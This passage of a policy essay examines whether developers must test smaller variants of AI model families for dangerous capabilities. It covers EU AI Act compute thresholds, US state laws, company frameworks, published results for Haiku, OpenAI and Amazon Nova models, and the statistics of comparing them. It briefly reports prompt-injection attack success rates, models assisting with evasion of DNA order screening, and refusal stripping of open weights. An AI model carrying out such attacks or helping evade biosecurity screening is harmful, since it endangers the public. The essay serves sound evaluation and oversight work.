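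OpenAI could probably meet the general part of the test for gpt-oss-20b, because the model outscores gpt-oss-120b on only a few results, and by tiny margins. But OpenAI has published no biology or hacking scores for the smaller model. The code is also stricter than the reasoning in Google's model cards. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results that Google listed for both, so it would be hard to treat the ordinary version of 3.1 Pro as the reference model for Flash.

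### When does a family count as one model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as a single model. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission considers a model to begin with the "large pre-training run", the main stage of training that builds general abilities. It treats anything the same developer later makes from that run as the same model. Google's MedGemma models therefore seem to be versions of Gemma 3 rather than new models, despite their extra medical training.

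A small variant that the developer trains from scratch has its own large pre-training run, which suggests it is a separate model. Pruned and distilled variants are harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to draw clear boundaries around a model.

Developers may nevertheless document a family as a unit. EU law requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers all five sizes of Gemma 4. Google describes the later models as "based on Gemma 4". The shared summary doesn't settle whether the five are legally one model, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows different models to share a summary if its content would be identical for each. Google trained the 12B from scratch on a new architecture, so under the guidelines it looks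 like a separate model.

A joint summary also leaves out differences between sizes that matter for safety. Google includes audio in the family's training data, though only three of the five sizes accept audio as input. It used Gemini 3 models, which are outside the family, to generate some of the data, but the summary doesn't show whether some sizes learned more from those models than others did.

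Under the code, "model" in a risk assessment covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A small version that a million people download each month is part of the assessment even if it is the weakest. So even if a whole family were legally one model, this definition would weaken the argument that testing the largest member is enough. The report must also describe how the risks and safeguards differ between versions.

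The developer must also give outside evaluators the version that is most capable with regard to the risk in question, whatever its size. For hacking, that could be a small model with extra security training. When a developer compares models to claim that one is "similarly safe or safer", the code treats each version separately, so a result for ordinary Small would not cover the version tuned for biology.

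### Which open families do the EU duties cover?

All of this applies only to models with systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A developer can contest the presumption, but has to provide the evidence. For models that use all their parameters at once, the Commission suggests the estimate

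$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed actually used.

Applying these methods to developers' published figures gives rough totals. For gpt-oss, the table assumes that OpenAI's H100 chips ran at half their top speed, as the Commission does in its example.

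| Model | Basis for the estimate | Operations | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million chip-hours | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 0.21 million chip-hours | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
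| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | No |

The totals could be somewhat higher, because developers must also count the computing used to generate any training data that isn't public. But gpt-oss-120b would need roughly three times as much computing to cross the threshold, and Gemma 3 27B roughly four times as much. Google doesn't give a token count for Gemma 4, but its 31B model would have to be trained on about 54 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, nearly four times as many as Gemma 3 27B was trained on. Gemma 3 1B is below $10^{23}$, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

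Of these models, only Llama 3.1 405B appears to fall under the systemic-risk duties. Because it was already on the market, Meta has until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rule written for testing only the largest model probably doesn't cover most of the open families that prompted questions about the practice. It is mainly relevant to families with a very large flagship, most of which are closed.

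The Commission's counting method also favours distilled models. A developer must include the compute used to train any weights it reuses, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. Meta pruned its 1B model from Llama 3.1 8B, so the 1B model's total includes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations from the larger model, roughly ten times what its own further training used. If Meta had instead started from random weights and trained the model on a powerful teacher's outputs, the teacher's training would not have counted.

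The Commission can close this gap by designating a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, provided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to work on the designation criteria. The experts who led the drafting of the code worry that the threshold will cover too many models. They expected the code to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed $10^{25}$ operations.

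The Commission gained enforcement powers over covered models on August 2, 2026. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to keep relying mostly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers if those fail.

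### When someone else modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this threshold never applies to the original developer.

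The one-third threshold is about 700,000 chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, or $2.1 million at $3 an hour. For gpt-oss-20b it is about 70,000 chip-hours, or $210,000, so a company that retrains the smaller model reaches it much sooner. The Commission argues that this is fair because the same modification also takes less computing on a small model.

METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open model and publishes the new weights. If the original has systemic risk, the start-up takes on the full safety duties once its retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original is gpt-oss, crossing that threshold brings only the ordinary duties, such as those on copyright and training data. Those duties don't include testing whether the new model can help with weapons. Someone who only strips out the refusals uses far less computing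 than the threshold and normally takes on no duties as a developer.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, so even Llama 3.1 405B seems to fall below the threshold. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model.

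A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and it has no equivalent of the EU's test for similar models. It doesn't cover a small model whose own training run is below the threshold, even if that model was distilled from one that is covered.

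New York's legislature tried to close that gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the original text is better evidence of legislators' concerns than of developers' current obligations.

California's law also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Whether it must test a smaller variant may therefore depend on what it has promised in that framework.

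### What the companies' own frameworks require

The frameworks differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. The trigger for unexpected gains is sensible for a small variant that turns out to be stronger than its size suggests, but OpenAI has to run some tests on the variant to discover such a gain. The framework also calls for a new review when a change in how OpenAI releases a model, such as publishing its weights, makes the earlier report inapplicable.

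The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. A small model trained with less effective compute than the flagship would not have met the first condition, even if it had specialised in hacking.

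Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in April 2026, uses the "material increase" comparison that Google used to clear several Flash models. Under this comparison, a newer model can score somewhat higher than the reference model, whereas the EU code allows only negligible or minor gains.

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework excluded Muse Glimmer because its general capability was lower, so a small model that was weak overall but strong in one dangerous field could also be excluded.

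## What check of a smaller variant would be enough?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have each published dangerous-capability findings for smaller models instead of relying entirely on larger ones, but they repeat different amounts of the expensive testing.

### Anthropic's Haiku models

Haiku is the small size in Anthropic's Claude family, below Sonnet and Opus. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, its two most recent larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, both had ASL-3 safeguards. For biological risks, Anthropic requires these safeguards when a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic therefore couldn't use the larger models' results to show that Haiku 4.5 was safe without them.

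Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes "rule-out" evaluations, all automated, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming because they take a lot of resources, and skipped pre-release testing by government partners because Haiku was not a frontier model. But it tested several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, and reported results from the version that scored highest on most tests. It compared Haiku with Sonnet 4, an older mid-sized model released with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

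| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 69% | 74% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 32% | 36% |
| Reading scientific figures (FigQA) | 49% | 40% |
| Long virology task 1 | 76% | 60% |
| Long virology task 2 | 17% | 58% |
| Hard software problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were enough for Haiku. That seems reasonable overall, but some of Haiku's scores were unexpectedly high. It scored 16 points higher than Sonnet 4 on the first virology task. In a test of evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, Haiku scored 50% on the one criterion that models still often failed, while Sonnet 4.5, a larger model with ASL-3 safeguards, scored 42%. Anthropic attributed the virology result mainly to the design of genetic sequences, and noted that Haiku did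 badly on that part of the second virology task. This is fair evidence that the skill was unreliable, but Anthropic would have learned the most by having an expert spend a few hours testing it.

The small model's status had changed a year later, when Anthropic (2026) treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold, which covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for someone with a basic technical background. That is close to the danger that had defined ASL-3 in biology. Anthropic again used only automated tests in this field, because the model was "not at the frontier".

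For the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic made an upper-bound argument. It estimated that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and another large model, Mythos 5.1, were all well ahead of Haiku 5.5, and none of them met the threshold. Unlike Meta with Llama 3.2, Anthropic had tested the small model in the relevant field before making this argument. In another exception, Haiku beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic gave Haiku the same biological safeguards as Opus 5, and gave Opus 5.5 broader ones that also restrict some biology research.

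Anthropic did not assume that Haiku would behave as safely as the other models in its family. Attackers who hid instructions in content the model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases for Haiku, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5. But Haiku refused slightly more harmful computer tasks, 82.6% compared with 79.5% for Opus 5.5.

### OpenAI's and Amazon's smaller models

OpenAI has recently avoided having to prove that its small models are less dangerous. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the company was treating a model from its faster Instant line as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same classification for the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to each. In August, OpenAI kept that classification for updated versions of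 Sol and Luna.

This approach is cautious, and it works because the models are closed, but each size's behavior still needs testing. In one test of hidden instructions, Terra, the middle model, resisted 94.6% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for Luna. OpenAI also had Sol answer past ChatGPT conversations again to forecast how often it would give unsafe answers, but did not do this for Terra or Luna. Users don't always choose the small model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a "mini" version takes over when they reach a usage limit.

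Amazon repeated the expensive tests on Nova 2.0 Lite. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) compared it with Nova Premier, Amazon's older flagship. Lite was about level with Premier on ProtocolQA (49% against 48%) and VCT (29% against 30%), and ahead on hazardous chemistry (71% against 66%). When testers guided the models through 40 hacking challenges, Lite solved six and Premier three. Premier's results would therefore have been a poor upper bound for Lite.

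Amazon's security experts tested Lite on realistic practice networks, first alone and then with human help. METR reviewed Amazon's results on AI research, including transcripts, and agreed that the model was below the threshold. For weapons, Nemesys Insights, an outside company, ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study put the model below Amazon's overall threshold, but found that it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon added extra filters and monitoring in response.

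None of the automated tests that Krishna and colleagues describe focuses on radiological weapons, so comparing scores on those tests could not have revealed the problem. The finding would be more useful if they had reported the size of the effect, or whether Premier has it too. It is still the best evidence here that automated tests alone can miss an important problem.

Krishna and colleagues also call the results "indicative" of Nova Act, an agent product that runs on a customised version of Lite. So a thoroughly tested small model can become the reference for another variant.

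### A graded check

Anthropic's treatment of Haiku is close to a workable general rule, and the EU code adds the requirement to compare models separately for each risk. The evidence on how small variants differ suggests how to complete the check:

1. Run the automated tests on every variant, in every dangerous domain. Use a version without refusals, the highest reasoning effort and the tools an attacker would have. Run refusal tests on the version that people will actually get, including official compressed copies.
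2. Compare each variant with the threshold, where the test has one, and with the largest model.
3. Repeat the expensive tests in any domain where the gap between the models is small, the training recipe differs, or a score is out of line with the rest.

The two comparisons in the second step serve different purposes. Anthropic could compare Haiku 4.5's 36.6% on hard software problems with its own 50% mark without referring to a larger model. A developer needs the comparison with the largest model when it wants to rely on that model's uplift study or expert sessions instead of repeating them on the smaller one.

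A small gap matters only if the largest model is fairly close to the threshold, which gpt-oss-120b was not in hacking.

A smaller variant trained with a different recipe needs new tests only in the domains the difference could affect. Extra training in operating a web browser is a reason to repeat hacking tests but probably not virology tests. A variant that had extra biology training, or learned from a stronger teacher model outside the family, needs closer examination even if its automated scores are low.

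The third trigger applies when a small model scores ten or fifteen points below the larger one on most tests but matches or beats it on a dangerous skill. The developer could first have a few experts examine that skill, and run a full uplift study only if they find something worrying.

Amazon's radiological result suggests that the lack of a good automated test for a domain should be another trigger. A low score in virology can't substitute for the missing test. The developer has to write a suitable question set or go straight to the expensive test.

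If the largest model is above the threshold, the developer can compare the variant with a model it has already cleared, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4, or treat the variant as above the threshold too, as OpenAI did with Luna.

### How many questions does the comparison need?

Suppose the large model answers 60% of a question set correctly and the small one 52%. Part of the 8-point gap may be luck, because another set of equally hard questions would have given different scores. If the two scores come from independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

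$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two scores and $n$ is the number of questions each model answers. OpenAI has used a virology set of 350 questions. At that size the margin is about 7.3 points, so the gap is just large enough to show that the large model is better. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, which gives a margin of about 13.2. The small model could then be anywhere from 21 points behind to 5 points ahead, and the test can't show which model is better.

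If the true gap is 8 points, even a 350-question test has only about a 57% chance of detecting it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 600 questions.

There is a cheaper way to narrow the margin. Both models normally answer the same questions, so their scores aren't really independent. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to separate them. Let $b$ be the share that only the large model gets right and $c$ the share that only the small one gets right. The gap is $b-c$, and its margin is

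$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

All three rows below have the same 8-point gap. In the first, one model's success on a question doesn't depend on the other's, so the margins are the same as for independent samples.

| Only the large model is right | Only the small model is right | Margin, 350 questions | Margin, 108 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.8% | 20.8% | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| 14% | 6% | 4.6 | 8.3 |
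| 12% | 4% | 4.1 | 7.4 |

In the last row, even the 108-question set shows that the large model is better. The developer needs no new questions and only has to keep the two models' individual answers and compare them. How much this helps depends on how often the models fail on the same questions, which is likely to be common if they had similar training.

In Anthropic's results, Haiku 4.5 trailed by 5 points on ProtocolQA, and the margin of error under the independent formula is about 12 points if Anthropic used all 108 questions. Haiku trailed by 22 points on the hacking challenges, but there were only 32 of them, so the margin is almost 24. If Sonnet 4 also solved every challenge Haiku solved, the two models differed on seven challenges, all in Sonnet's favour, and two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If Haiku solved two that Sonnet failed,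 the figure rises to about 6.5%, and the result is no longer significant by the usual standard. Anthropic gives only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

The developer should also decide in advance what an unclear result means. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the small model is weaker, so the developer should follow it with more questions or the expensive test.

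Checking more variants makes an error more likely. Suppose a developer compares four small variants with the largest model in five domains, and every variant is as capable as the largest model. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing the variant to be weaker. If the 20 comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. A developer can guard against this by requiring a clearer gap when it makes many comparisons.

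Statistical margins also account only for chance variation in the score. If the testers gave the small model a poor prompt or too few attempts, using more questions will narrow the margin without correcting the score.

### The cost, and who can pay it

Automated tests cost little to run. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* gives a price of $0.50 per million output tokens for most requests. At that price, a thousand questions with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $10, and ten repetitions about $100. Hacking challenges cost more because the model works through many steps and may need many attempts. Anthropic's test of Haiku 4.5 allowed 30 attempts at each of 32 challenges, or 960 runs, though these take mostly computer time.

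Studies with people are far more expensive. Paying 800 participants $100 each would cost $80,000 before the developer hired anyone to design the study or grade the plans. Repeating the study for five sizes would be hard to justify when four of them are clearly weaker and made in the same way.

Small developers may have the computing power to run a question set but no access to a good one, since publishing detailed questions about pathogens would be risky and would let the answers leak into training data. They may also lack staff who can judge a worrying answer. Outside evaluators could keep the questions private and run them for many developers. METR's review of Amazon's transcripts suggests another fairly cheap option, in which the developer runs the tests and an outsider checks whether the developer tried hard enough.

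The amount of testing should also depend on the model. A company releasing a weak translation model doesn't need 800 volunteers. It can run the automated tests and stop if the scores are far below the thresholds. A small company that tunes a strong open model for drug discovery has more to check.

### What no check before release can cover

Fine-tuning the small variant before release can't show what other people will do with an open model years later, when computing may be cheaper and they will have stronger models to help train it. For example, someone who retrains Llama 3.2 in 2026 can use the outputs of models that did not exist when Meta released it in 2024.

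After release, the developer or a hosting site could still run the automated tests on the most popular modified copies. This would catch a model that a start-up had unintentionally made more dangerous, but it would miss copies that people keep private.

A developer of a closed model can accept a fairly narrow margin below the threshold because it controls any later training. For an open model, the margin also has to allow for training by other people. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a small open variant scores 42 after the developer's own fine-tuning. It passes, but a later gain of eight points would bring it to the threshold. Eight points is half of Haiku 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 on one virology task.
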